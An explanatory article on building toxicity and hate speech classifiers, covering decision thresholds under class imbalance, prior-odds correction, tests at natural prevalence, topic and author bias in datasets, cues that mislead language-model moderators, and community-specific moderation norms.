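Changing the threshold does not change the trained model. Lowering it flags more comments, which raises both recall and the false positive rate. If scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let a be the harm of flagging an acceptable comment and b the harm of missing a violation. Flagging a comment with violation probability p is worthwhile if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, so the threshold is a / (a + b). If missing a violation is nine times as harmful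 as a false flag, the threshold is 0.1.

Suppose a model learns as well as possible from data balanced to contain equal numbers of violations and acceptable comments, and the site flags every comment that scores above 0.5. If only 1% of the site's comments are actually violations, the site is flagging every comment with more than a 1% chance of being one. It is therefore treating a missed violation as 99 times as bad as a false flag, probably without anyone having decided to.

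Experiments outside moderation support moving the threshold rather than resampling. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, describes 2022 work on logistic regression in which undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all made models estimate much too high a probability for the minority class. None of the three raised AUC, and changing the threshold improved the balance between false positives and false negatives just as much. A 2024 comparison of 1,566 models on four health databases also found that random resampling generally didn't improve AUC and led to overestimated risks. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that probabilities from models built from decision trees became steadily less accurate as oversampling increased.

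Much of the older literature couldn't have detected this harm. None of the 71 empirical studies in the SMOTE review reported calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. They often measured recall, which rises when a method makes a model flag more cases.

The threshold needs to be set on data with the community's real prevalence of violations, which is why Wulczyn and colleagues used only their random comments to set theirs. A set with an artificial class ratio can also work if the calculation weights each class by its real share. Another option is to change the mix of the test set, and *MoMoE* (2025) does this to test subreddit classifiers with 5% and 10% violations. Weighting the classes and changing the mix both rest on the same assumption as the *24sata* table, that only the prevalence differs.

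### Comparisons on moderation data

Results for text are mixed. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (Nge, Su and colleagues, 2026) combined SMOTE with class weights and tested six models on four hate speech datasets. The models ranged from one based on weighted word counts to gpt-oss-20b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025. Macro-F1 rose in 11 of the 24 model-dataset pairs, fell in 11 and stayed the same in 2.

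Most of the changes were small. On comments from Gab and Reddit, no model's macro-F1 moved by more than 0.007. On sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, 11% of which were hateful, macro-F1 rose from 0.802 to 0.821 for the language model DeBERTa and fell from 0.811 to 0.776 for RoBERTa. The clearest gain was on a dataset with much implicit hate, where gpt-oss-20b's macro-F1 rose from 0.483 to 0.566, although its accuracy fell from 76% to 70%. Macro-F1 fell for four of the other five models there.

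These comparisons probably understate what correction can do, because the baseline for the neural models already included some balanced sampling. They also used a single random split of the data, so small differences may be due to chance. None of the datasets had a share of hate speech near 1%.

Class weights look better in *CoGate-LSTM* (2025), where they raised BERT's F1 on toxic comments from 77.4% to 81.2% on development data. The share of comments with every label correct fell slightly, from 95.7% to 95.5%. The experiment compared only weighted and unweighted models, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a lower threshold would have produced.

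Focal loss has no clear advantage over simple class weights. *MUTEX* (2026), on finding toxic phrases in Urdu, reports an F1 of 60.0% with class weights and 59.4% with focal loss. *ART* (2025) includes an imbalanced set of film reviews, though not moderation data. Over 20 runs on the reviews, the average macro-F1 was 0.726 without correction, 0.725 with focal loss, 0.717 with oversampling and 0.684 with undersampling, the only method that was clearly worse.

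*Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) treats the choice between weighted and focal loss as something to test separately for each task rather than infer from the class ratio. That seems sensible given how inconsistent the results are. A fair test would also include an uncorrected model with a well-chosen threshold, since this takes almost no effort to try.

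### Correcting scores for the real prevalence

A site that has already trained on balanced data can correct the scores afterwards. The calculation uses odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

new odds = old odds × (target prior odds / training prior odds).

The prior odds are the odds of a violation before anyone looks at the text. They are 1 in balanced training data and 1/99 in a community where 1% of comments are violations. For a comment with a score of 0.90, the old odds are 0.90/0.10, or 9. The new odds are 9 × 1/99, or 0.091, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.083, or one in twelve. A comment would need an original score of 0.99 to have an even chance of being a violation.

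The formula replaces the prior odds in Bayes' theorem. Dividing the classifier's odds by the prior odds in the training data leaves the ratio p(x|1)/p(x|0), and multiplying that ratio by the community's prior odds gives the odds of a violation in the community. The same correction works for class weights if the training prior odds are first multiplied by the ratio of the weights. Focal loss can't be corrected this simply, because its factor depends on the score of each comment.

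The correction makes the scores usable as probabilities and shows which threshold to choose. It never changes the order of the comments, so it can't make a classifier better at distinguishing insults from jokes.

The correction also requires accurate scores. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, point out that modern neural networks generally don't provide them, and recommend calibrating the scores first. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction doesn't change the size of an error in the log odds. If a classifier's original odds are twice as high as they should be, the corrected odds will be too.

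If nobody knows the new prevalence, an algorithm by Saerens and others estimates it from unlabelled comments. It starts with a guess, uses it to correct every score, averages the corrected scores to get the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) offers a newer method. Like the correction itself, both methods rely on p(x|y) being unchanged.

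### When the correction fails

Within one community, sampling can be designed to meet the condition. If a subreddit's moderators take equally large random samples of removed and acceptable comments, they change only the class ratio. Wikipedia's attack dataset may not meet the condition, because the acceptable comments by blocked users may well be more heated than ordinary ones.

Between communities, the condition often fails because people talk about different things and break the rules in different ways. Suppose that "I'll kill you" is nine times as common in violations as in acceptable comments on a news site. A classifier trained on balanced data from the site gives it a score of 0.90. On a gaming forum with 1% violations, players use the phrase equally often in both kinds of comment, so it says nothing about whether a comment breaks the rules, and the correct probability is 1%. The prior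 correction gives 8.3%. (These numbers are invented.)

Wu and Resnick give a more general reason to doubt that p(x|y) stays fixed. That assumption makes sense when the class produces the features, as when a disease produces symptoms. With toxicity, the words come first and readers then judge them, so covariate shift, in which only the mix of texts changes, may be a more reasonable assumption. Even then, a given classifier score may not correspond to the same probability of toxicity everywhere, because texts with different probabilities can receive the same score.

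In their sample from August 2021, a comment with a Perspective score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter/X. On all three platforms, fewer than half of the comments with that score were toxic.

In May 2022, a change to the Perspective API suddenly lowered the scores of many comments, although people's behaviour had presumably not changed that week. Estimates based on fixed score distributions within each class fell sharply. Estimates based on a fixed relation between score and probability, fitted separately for the old and new versions of the API, changed only slightly.

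Wrongly assuming that the distribution of scores within each class is fixed does less harm when the classifier is good. In one of Wu and Resnick's simulations, a method that made this mistake estimated a prevalence of 98% from a weak classifier's scores, when the true prevalence was 33%. In a similar simulation with a strong classifier, the estimate was 63% and the true prevalence was 60%. Wu and Resnick advise against estimating prevalence with a classifier from another dataset unless people have labelled at least some of the new comments.

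### Tests at natural prevalence

*HateDay* tests detectors on a sample with the class ratio of a real platform. Tonneau and colleagues started from an archive of all the tweets, about 375 million, posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. The archive saved each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted, so Twitter had little time to remove anything. They drew 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and each of four countries. Three trained annotators labelled every sampled tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4%.

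They tested the Perspective API, the most downloaded open hate speech detectors for each language, and two general language models from 2024, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The detectors averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short tests for known difficulties, 40% on existing academic datasets, and 9.4% on the random tweets. The results for English were as follows.

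| Detector | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 88.5% | 4.6% |
| Aya 23 8B | 36.1% | 87.4% | 3.5% |
| Best open detector | 38.2% | 82.2% | 9.0% |
| Perspective API | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |

Part of this fall follows from how average precision is calculated. A detector that ranks tweets at random has an average precision equal to the prevalence of hate speech, which was 0.4% for English. Perspective's 10.1% is therefore about 25 times better than chance, even though Perspective would be of little use for automatic removal. The same detector could score several times higher on a dataset with more hate speech without being any better at recognising it.

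Rarity was only one cause. The detectors often confused hateful tweets with offensive tweets that attacked no group, which were between 2.5 and 19 times as common, depending on the language or country. On average, these offensive tweets made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets. Detectors also did better where academic datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples. Political hate, for instance, was often more common on Twitter than in the datasets. The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance.

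The individual results are uncertain because the samples contained only 31 (Kenya) to 430 (India) hateful tweets. The two language models are also small and far weaker than those available in 2026, and each received only one prompt. Better models may have much lower false positive rates, but their precision will still depend on prevalence.

Tonneau and colleagues concluded that the detectors made too many errors to remove tweets automatically, and calculated how much work the detectors would save human reviewers. Reviewing the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most samples. At the average prevalence of 0.7%, roughly one to three of every ten tweets reviewed would be hateful. To catch more than 80%, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million English tweets a day.

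The review workload is more manageable for a smaller stream. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) estimated that, with a model adapted to Nigerian Twitter, moderators would have to review about 10,000 flagged Nigerian tweets a day to deal with 60% of the hateful ones. Platforms may be able to do better than either estimate, since they also have private models, user reports and each account's history.

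## Topics and authors mistaken for violations

Changing the class ratio changes how readily a classifier flags comments. The words that separate violations from acceptable comments in its training data determine which comments it flags first, and some of those words may be harmless. If most comments about football in a dataset are insulting, "football" predicts the label, and a classifier will use it along with the insults. Topic bias is a link like this between a subject and a label that holds in the dataset but not in general.

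### How a harmless word becomes evidence

A common way to find such words is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a class occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, define it for a word t and a class c as

PMI(t, c) = log [ p(t, c) / (p(t) × p(c)) ].

Suppose that a dataset has 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are violations, and that the word "referee" occurs in 50 comments, 40 of them violations. Then p(t, c) is 0.004, p(t) is 0.005 and p(c) is 0.1. The ratio is 0.004 / 0.0005 = 8, and its logarithm to base 2 is 3. A comment with "referee" in it is eight times as likely to be a violation as a comment picked at random, 80% against 10%. (These counts are invented.)

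A well-fitted classifier that uses only the word "referee" would give "The referee had a good game" a score of 0.80. An insult that occurs in 200 comments, 160 of them violations, has the same PMI as "referee", so the counts can't show which word is offensive. The difference appears only in new data, where the insult will probably still be associated with violations and "referee" may not be.

PMI can also be high on very little evidence. If a word occurs in just one comment and that comment is a violation, the word gets the highest possible value here, log₂ 10, or about 3.3.

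Such a link can be useful to the community it came from. If a forum's football threads do attract more insults, giving football comments a higher score helps moderators find the insults and will improve the classifier's results on the forum's own data. But it also harms people who discuss football politely, because their comments are more likely to be mistaken for violations. This harm grows if the link weakens, for instance because the people posting the insults leave or another forum adopts the classifier.

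### Football commentators on Twitter

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, showed the problem in a dataset of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had published in 2016. The tweets don't come from one community, but they cover a similarly narrow range of topics because Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for terms that often accompany abuse. Many of the tweets were about women working as football commentators, and many of those tweets were sexist.

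Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText, a fast and simple text classifier, on six datasets. Macro-F1 was generally lower where fewer of the abusive texts contained an openly abusive word, since veiled abuse is harder to recognise. The Waseem and Hovy dataset was an exception. Only 44% of its abusive tweets contained such a word, yet macro-F1 was 80.5%, compared with 71.8% on another dataset where the share was 51%.

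The words with the highest PMI for abuse suggested why. In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, the top ten included "commentator", "football", "announcer", "sport" and "driver". In a second Twitter dataset, which Founta and others had sampled almost at random, all ten were swear words, slurs or insults.

Wiegand and colleagues then ran the classifier on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, but human readers judged at most about 5% to be abusive. Even if the classifier caught all 25 or so abusive tweets, about 325 of its 350 flags were wrong, and its false positive rate was at least 68%.

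In another test, they picked 25 words they judged unrelated to abuse from the 100 with the highest PMI. They removed these words from the data and retrained the classifier, and macro-F1 fell from 80.5% to 74.7%, although the 25 words were only 0.2% of the vocabulary. When they removed 17 of the search terms instead, it fell to 76.3%. Even 74.7% probably overestimates how well the classifier recognises abuse, because topic words outside the top 100 were still in the data.

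Testing on a different dataset is a broader check, because a link between football and abuse is unlikely to appear in both datasets. The table gives macro-F1 for four of the six datasets. "Wikipedia" is an extended version of the talk page data, and "Kumar" consists of posts from Facebook pages on topics that tend to attract abuse.

| Training data | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on Founta | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Kumar |
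|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 88.2% | 85.8% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| Founta | 84.7% | 87.3% | 64.8% | 61.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy | 61.2% | 60.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Kumar | 69.3% | 65.9% | 59.2% | 70.4% |

The classifiers trained on Wikipedia discussion pages and on Founta's tweets each lost less than three points when tested on the other's dataset, despite the difference in platform. Both datasets contain mostly open abuse, and swear words are much the same across platforms. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets lost at least 19 points on each of the other three datasets.

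Topic bias can't account for all of that loss. Waseem and Hovy labelled only racism and sexism, so their "neither" class includes other kinds of abuse, as Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko point out. A classifier's training data therefore includes insults labelled acceptable. The football test is clearer evidence of topic bias, because flagging a polite tweet about a match is an error under either definition of abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) later argue in *Implicitly abusive language* that the existing datasets make veiled abuse hard to learn and that their design has to change.

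### Sampling method or source of the texts

The six datasets in the 2019 comparison differed in both where their texts came from and how researchers had chosen them. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated these factors by using both sampling methods on each of two sources, the Wikipedia data and 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. From each source, they drew random samples of 20,000 comments and samples of the same size in which every comment contained a word such as "immigration", "muslim" or "feminism". They trained and tested a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on each kind of sample.

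| Sample | Share of abusive comments | F1 on abusive comments |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random | 9.5% | 65.6% |
| Wikipedia, topic words | 6.2% | 52.0% |
| Civil Comments, random | 8.1% | 33.7% |
| Civil Comments, topic words | 9.3% | 28.9% |
| Civil Comments, "Trump" only | 13.6% | 38.9% |

Topic sampling lowered F1 by 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments, but F1 on the two random samples differed by 32 points. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the texts can matter more than the sampling method. They also found that the topic matters a lot, since the classifier did better on comments about Trump than on a random sample.

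Razo and Kübler put the effect of sampling at about 1%, which seems too low. Macro-F1, calculated from their results for each class, falls by 6.6 points on Wikipedia and 2.7 on Civil Comments. The smaller share of abuse in the topic sample may explain part of the fall on Wikipedia, but it can't explain the fall on Civil Comments, where that share rose.

Razo and Kübler also object to the count of openly abusive texts, for which Wiegand and colleagues used an automatically extended list of 2,989 abusive words. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, 77% of the acceptable ones contained at least one word from that list. The list was extended from a shorter one of 551 words, which included "aloof" and "gossip". Only 151 of the 551 words remained after three native speakers checked them. Counted with those 151 words, open abuse appeared in 64% of the abusive comments in the random Wikipedia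 sample and 65% of those in the topic sample. The Waseem and Hovy dataset first looked odd because of counts made with the extended list, which is a doubtful measure.

The football test doesn't depend on that word list, and Razo and Kübler's reproduction has no similar test. They trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of sample, so their results show how hard it is to recognise the abuse in that sample. A classifier that had learnt to treat the word "immigration" as a sign of abuse would have scored higher for it in their test. They left testing on samples biased differently from the training data for future work.

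### A few prolific authors

The Waseem and Hovy dataset also takes most of its racist and sexist tweets from very few authors. One wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) had already reported 1,927 racist tweets by a single user. A classifier can do well on such data by recognising how these people write or what they write about, without learning much about racism or sexism. Wiegand and colleagues call this author bias.

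Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, measured how much recognising authors can inflate a classifier's test score. Some tweets had disappeared by the time they collected the dataset, leaving 14,949 tweets by 1,590 users. They calculated that a program that recognised just two of these users, and ignored what everyone else wrote, would reach a macro-F1 of 87%.

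Arango and colleagues then examined two neural-network methods from 2017 and 2018, whose published F1 on this dataset was 93% and 94%. In both evaluations, information from the test data had leaked into training. The 2018 method, for example, oversampled the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet were in both the training and test sets. With those errors corrected, macro-F1 was 73% and 80%. They next split the data so that no user had tweets in both sets, and merged racist and sexist tweets into one class. Macro-F1 fell to 44% and 35%, and the methods found only 15% and 4% of the hateful tweets.

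Both writing style and topic contribute to that drop. Prolific authors tend to return to the same subjects, so a split by author also separates topics. The distinction matters little to a moderation team, because either way the classifier performs worse on authors who weren't in its training data.

An author cap limits how many comments one person can contribute to the training data. Arango and colleagues allowed each user at most 250 tweets per class, which left 5,576 tweets, 1,490 of them hateful. A few users still dominated the hateful class, so the researchers added 1,430 hateful tweets from another dataset under the same cap. They trained both methods on the original and the new data and tested them on 9,000 tweets from a 2019 competition on hate speech against immigrants and women.

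| Method and training data | Hateful tweets flagged | Other tweets flagged | F1 on hateful tweets | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method, original data | 12.5% | 4.1% | 21.1% | 47.5% |
| 2017 method, capped and extended data | 64.4% | 57.6% | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| 2018 method, original data | 13.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% | 47.2% |
| 2018 method, capped and extended data | 87.3% | 67.5% | 62.3% | 54.1% |

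F1 on hateful tweets more than doubled, which Arango and colleagues present as evidence that the distribution of users matters. But both methods also flagged more than half of the harmless tweets. The gap between the percentages of hateful and harmless tweets flagged, which shows how well a method separates the two, shrank from 8 points to 7 for the 2017 method and widened from 7 points to 20 for the 2018 method. Much of the improvement in F1 therefore came from flagging far more tweets of both kinds, perhaps because hateful tweets made up 42% of the new data and only 32% of the old.

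The experiment also can't separate the effect of the cap from that of the added tweets. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) counts 734 users who wrote hateful tweets in the combined data, compared with 443 in the original. A cap only reduces the influence of a few users, so the additional users came from the added tweets.

Even so, a community that knows who wrote each comment can easily cap the number of comments per author. The Wikipedia attack data has a loose cap for blocked users, at five comments per block. Splitting training and test data by author is easier still and, unlike a cap, discards nothing. Both methods require author information, which many public datasets omit. When Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of the 2019 competition which tweets shared an author, the organisers refused to say. They cited European privacy law and argued that detection should focus on language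 and not on users.

### Wikipedia comments about Wikipedia

Topic bias can also affect the acceptable class in a dataset built from one community's ordinary conversation. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko studied this in Wikipedia's toxicity data using latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, without labels. It treats each comment as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. They tried between 10 and 30 topics, found that 20 gave the most coherent word groups, and assigned each comment to its most probable topic.

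They then read the top words of each topic and sorted the 20 topics into three categories. The last two columns compare Wikipedia's acceptable comments with acceptable tweets from the Founta dataset.

| Category | Topics | All Wikipedia comments | Toxic Wikipedia comments | Acceptable Wikipedia comments | Acceptable tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ("think", "time", "life") | 2 | 26% | 48% | 24% | 51% |
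| Abuse, religion, nationality and similar | 7 | 20% | 34% | 18% | 28% |
| Wikipedia-specific ("article", "edit", "source") | 11 | 54% | 18% | 58% | 21% |

More than half of the acceptable comments are about running an encyclopedia. In one of these topics, with the top words "page", "Wikipedia" and "edit", only 0.4% of 10,471 comments were toxic. A classifier can label much of the data correctly by associating this vocabulary with acceptable comments.

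To see how this affects other sites, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko fine-tuned BERT (2018) on the Wikipedia data and tested it on tweets from the Founta dataset and the Waseem and Hovy dataset. The model recognised 94% of the tweets labelled abusive and 96% of the acceptable ones, but only 62% of the hateful, 35% of the racist and 26% of the sexist tweets. In all four classes of abuse, it did worst on tweets that the topic model assigned to the Wikipedia-specific category.

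Removing a topic also changes the size of the dataset and its class ratio, so they first tested those two factors separately. For the class ratio, they kept all the toxic comments and varied the number of randomly chosen acceptable ones. With more acceptable comments, the classifier recognised more of the acceptable tweets and fewer of the abusive ones. This trade-off barely showed in macro-F1, which differed by only 0.3 points between the balanced data and the full data (about nine acceptable comments for each toxic one).

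To test the effect of training set size, they compared balanced sets of 10,000 and 30,000 comments, repeating each run five times. Tripling the amount of the same kind of data did not change the average accuracy on Twitter for each class.

They then trained on one category of topics at a time, with 3,000 toxic comments and either 3,000 or 27,000 acceptable ones. The classifier trained only on Wikipedia-specific comments correctly labelled more of the abusive tweets than the others did, but far fewer of the acceptable ones. It had learnt to associate acceptable comments with Wikipedia topics, so it flagged many ordinary tweets.

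### What topic pruning gained

Topic pruning means removing comments on topics peculiar to the source. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko tried two versions. One removed only the acceptable comments on Wikipedia-specific topics, and the other removed all comments on those topics, which requires no labels. The table shows the share of tweets in each class that the classifier recognised.

| Test tweets | Full training data | Acceptable Wikipedia-specific comments removed | All Wikipedia-specific comments removed |
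|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Sexist | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Acceptable | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Macro-F1 | 89% | 91% | 90% |

The first version improved results for every class, whereas changing the class ratio had only reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. The results differ because the methods remove different comments. Random resampling removes the same proportion of acceptable comments from every topic, so talk about editing is still a reliable sign of an acceptable comment, and the classifier only becomes more likely to flag any comment.

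Pruning removes the easy cases, which the classifier could get right just by recognising Wikipedia's vocabulary. It then has to rely on how abuse differs from ordinary conversation. It no longer counts the absence of words such as "article" against a harmless tweet, and their presence does less to make an abusive tweet look harmless.

The class ratio may still explain some of the extra abuse the classifier detected, because removing those comments reduced the number of acceptable comments per toxic one from nine to about four. But that change alone should have lowered the accuracy on acceptable tweets, which instead rose.

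The gains were small, at two to five points on the abusive classes and one point on acceptable tweets. Because the figures are rounded, the one-point gain could be anything from almost nothing to two points, and Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko give no range over repeated runs for this experiment. The pruned classifier still missed 70% of the sexist tweets and 60% of the racist ones. Removing all the Wikipedia-specific comments lowered the share of racist tweets the classifier recognised.

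On Wikipedia's own comments, macro-F1 was 89% with and without pruning. This is reassuring for a community that wants to share a classifier without making it worse for its own use, though again, one kind of error could have increased and the other decreased without changing macro-F1.

The larger benefit of pruning may be that it reduces labelling work. The topic model works on unlabelled text, so researchers can prune comments before paying anyone to judge them. With ten judgements per comment, leaving out the Wikipedia-specific 54% would have saved about 860,000 of 1.6 million judgements, but it would also have lost about 2,800 toxic comments, nearly a fifth of all the toxic comments.

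### Adding harmless examples

A dataset's creators can add acceptable comments that contain the misleading words, instead of removing comments. Wiegand and colleagues suggest collecting random tweets that contain "commentator", "announcer", "football" or "sport", because few such tweets are sexist.

In the invented dataset above, "referee" occurred in 40 violations and 10 acceptable comments. Adding 350 acceptable comments that contain the word brings its total to 400 comments, of which 10% are violations. Violations now make up 1,000 of the 10,350 comments in the whole dataset, or 9.7%. The ratio in the PMI formula falls from 8 to 1.03, and PMI falls from 3 to about 0.05. The word is now almost useless as evidence of a violation, and no existing examples had to be removed.

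As with hard negatives, someone still has to check the additions, because at the upper estimate of 5% for the football tweets, about 17 of the 350 would be abusive. The method also corrects bias only in words somebody has noticed, and Wiegand and colleagues acknowledge that the Waseem and Hovy dataset has biased words besides these four.

Finding every misleading cue is hard even in carefully sampled data. Ramponi and Tonelli chose four hate speech datasets, from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the forum Stormfront, because their creators had avoided searching by keyword or user. In the Twitter data, the ten word fragments most strongly associated with hate speech, as measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI), still included "people" and "RT" (the mark of a repost). Averaging the scores across the four platforms removed "RT" from the top ten but kept "people". Comparing platforms can therefore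 reveal a bias specific to one of them, but not a bias they share.

Deciding which words are misleading also takes judgement. Two trained annotators classified the 200 most predictive fragments by whether they were potentially hateful and whether they referred to minorities. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.69 before they discussed their differences and 0.83 afterwards. Words for social groups are the hardest case, because they can be common in both abuse and harmless conversation.

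### Cues in newer models

Classifiers built on large language models still make errors that depend on the topic. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) trains classifiers on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One classifier, based on the model NV-Embed, tended to label harmless tweets about immigration as hateful. On the topic of the American right, it more often made the opposite error, labeling hateful posts as harmless.

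Moderators can also use a language model without training it on their own labels. Such a model can't pick up topic bias from the community's data, but it may have learnt to associate topics with violations from other data. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the harmless comments that GPT-4o (2024) wrongly called toxic contained no offensive term. To test whether topics play a part, they added a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless news comments, saying the comment came from a discussion about politics, the workplace, Democrats or Republicans. They compared the results with those for a neutral introduction.

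The effects were small. Mentioning politics raised the false positive rate of GPT-4 Turbo (2023) by 0.26 percentage points, or 13 comments in 5,000. The largest change was 1.16 points, for GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) and Republicans. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (2024) flagged slightly fewer comments when the introduction mentioned the workplace. An introduction is a weak substitute for a comment about politics, so the experiment may understate the effect, but none of the changes came close to the 70% error on football tweets.

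In a more recent study, *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that the word "you" was a much stronger cue. They had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) judge 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments. Among comments that most human raters had found harmless, the model flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater, judged against the majority of the other raters, flagged 6% and 10% of these two groups.

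Comments that say "you" might be ruder, so Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns. When they replaced "you" with "they" in clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, Haiku's flag rate fell from 28% to 20%. Replacing "they" with "you" in other harmless replies raised it from 10% to 15%. Changing the pronoun can turn a remark about someone into a remark addressed to them, which some readers would reasonably judge more harshly. But the pattern was just as strong among comments in which no rater had found anything toxic or insulting.

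The word "you" also affected Haiku's judgements on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages. When Yue and Vance asked it the question that each dataset's labellers had answered, about abuse, hate speech or personal attacks, it flagged harmless comments containing "you" 3 to 8 percentage points more often than harmless comments without it.

Haiku's labels for the news comments also showed toxicity rising with each level of reply, because replies deep in a thread address other people more often, while the human labels showed a slight fall. Telling the model that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made this false trend steeper. Giving it eight labelled examples also made the trend steeper, although they slightly improved its overall agreement with the raters.

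## One community's standards as the labelling rule

A classifier can flag a harmless comment because the community's own moderators would remove it. In r/askscience, for instance, moderators seem to remove comments that only say thank you, which people elsewhere would find polite. A classifier that learns this from the subreddit's moderation log has learnt a labelling norm, the standard by which the labellers judge comments. This differs from a labelling mistake, which goes against the labeller's own standard, as when a moderator misreads a joke and removes it but would restore it on a second look.

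### Telling a norm from a mistake

The simplest way to tell a moderator's random mistakes from a norm is to have the moderator judge the same comments again. Many random mistakes should disappear, but labels that follow a norm should stay the same. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) draws on earlier work that separates random variation, which no labelling project can avoid, from systematic disagreement, which depends on the text or the labeller.

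Some mistakes repeat, however. Alipour and colleagues describe a comment that AutoModerator removed because it contained the word "entrenched". The subreddit had banned transgender topics, and its filter matched the letters "tren". The filter would remove this comment every time, so only someone who knows the purpose of the ban can tell that the removal is a mistake.

Conflicting labels don't always involve a mistake. If different groups of workers judge two comments that contain the same phrase, most of one group may find the phrase offensive and most of the other may not, even though every worker applied a consistent standard.

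The distinction matters because a classifier can largely overcome random mistakes. If moderators get a share e of the labels wrong, whatever the text, the probability that a comment has the label "removed" is

e + (1 − 2e) × p,

where p is the probability without mistakes. With e = 0.1, a p of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and a p of 0.2 becomes 0.26. The comments keep their order, and each stays on the same side of 0.5, so with enough data the classifier makes the same decisions. More data doesn't help with the "tren" filter, and it makes the classifier follow a norm more closely.

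Norms are easier to infer from removed comments than from comments that stay online, because a comment that stays online may still break the rules. In the subreddits that Park and colleagues checked in 2020, moderators removed only about one in ten violations.

### Norms shared across Reddit and norms of one subreddit

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, used removals to identify which norms communities share. They collected 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits had removed over ten months in 2016 and 2017. For each subreddit, they trained a FastText classifier on its removed comments and an equal number of others. Each classifier then predicted whether its subreddit would have removed each of the 2.8 million comments.

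Researchers grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to remove the same comments, and used a topic model to sort the comments each group agreed on. Three people read examples from each topic and named the norm that the comments seemed to break.

| Type of norm | Number found | Where it applies | Examples of what moderators remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | 8 | Nearly all 100 subreddits | Personal attacks, racist or homophobic slurs, pornographic links |
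| Meso | 21 | Groups of 3 to 43 subreddits | Personal anecdotes, meme responses, mockery of religion |
| Micro | 15 | One subreddit | High-school science theories (r/askscience), guesses at other people's motives (r/BlackPeopleTwitter) |

Many of these norms appear in no written rule, so a model that receives only the rules can't know them.

The macro norms are the most convincing result, because at least 96 of the 100 classifiers had to agree on the comments. The other norms are less certain. The classifiers had an average F1 of only 71.4% on balanced data from their own subreddits, and the three readers couldn't name the norm in 32 of the 100 topics. Some of the norms they did name, such as those against talking about guns or referring to history, may reflect topic bias rather than real norms.

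A shared norm can also lead to opposite decisions. One of the eight macro norms concerns opposing views about Donald Trump, but whether moderators remove support or criticism of him depends on the subreddit.

### The same sentence in two communities

Suppose moderators in community A remove a certain sentence 90% of the time and moderators in community B remove it 10% of the time. If the sentence appears equally often in both, the overall removal rate is 50%. A classifier that sees only the text must produce the same output for the sentence in both communities.

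| Decision | Errors in A | Errors in B | All errors, equal traffic | All errors, 80% of traffic in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always remove | 10% | 90% | 50% | 26% |
| Always keep | 90% | 10% | 50% | 74% |
| Remove in A, keep in B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When the communities have equal traffic, the classifier is wrong half the time whichever label it assigns. A larger dataset or a better language model would not help, because the missing information isn't in the text. A classifier that is also given the community is wrong only 10% of the time. The remaining errors may come from mistakes, disagreements among moderators, or context such as the user's history.

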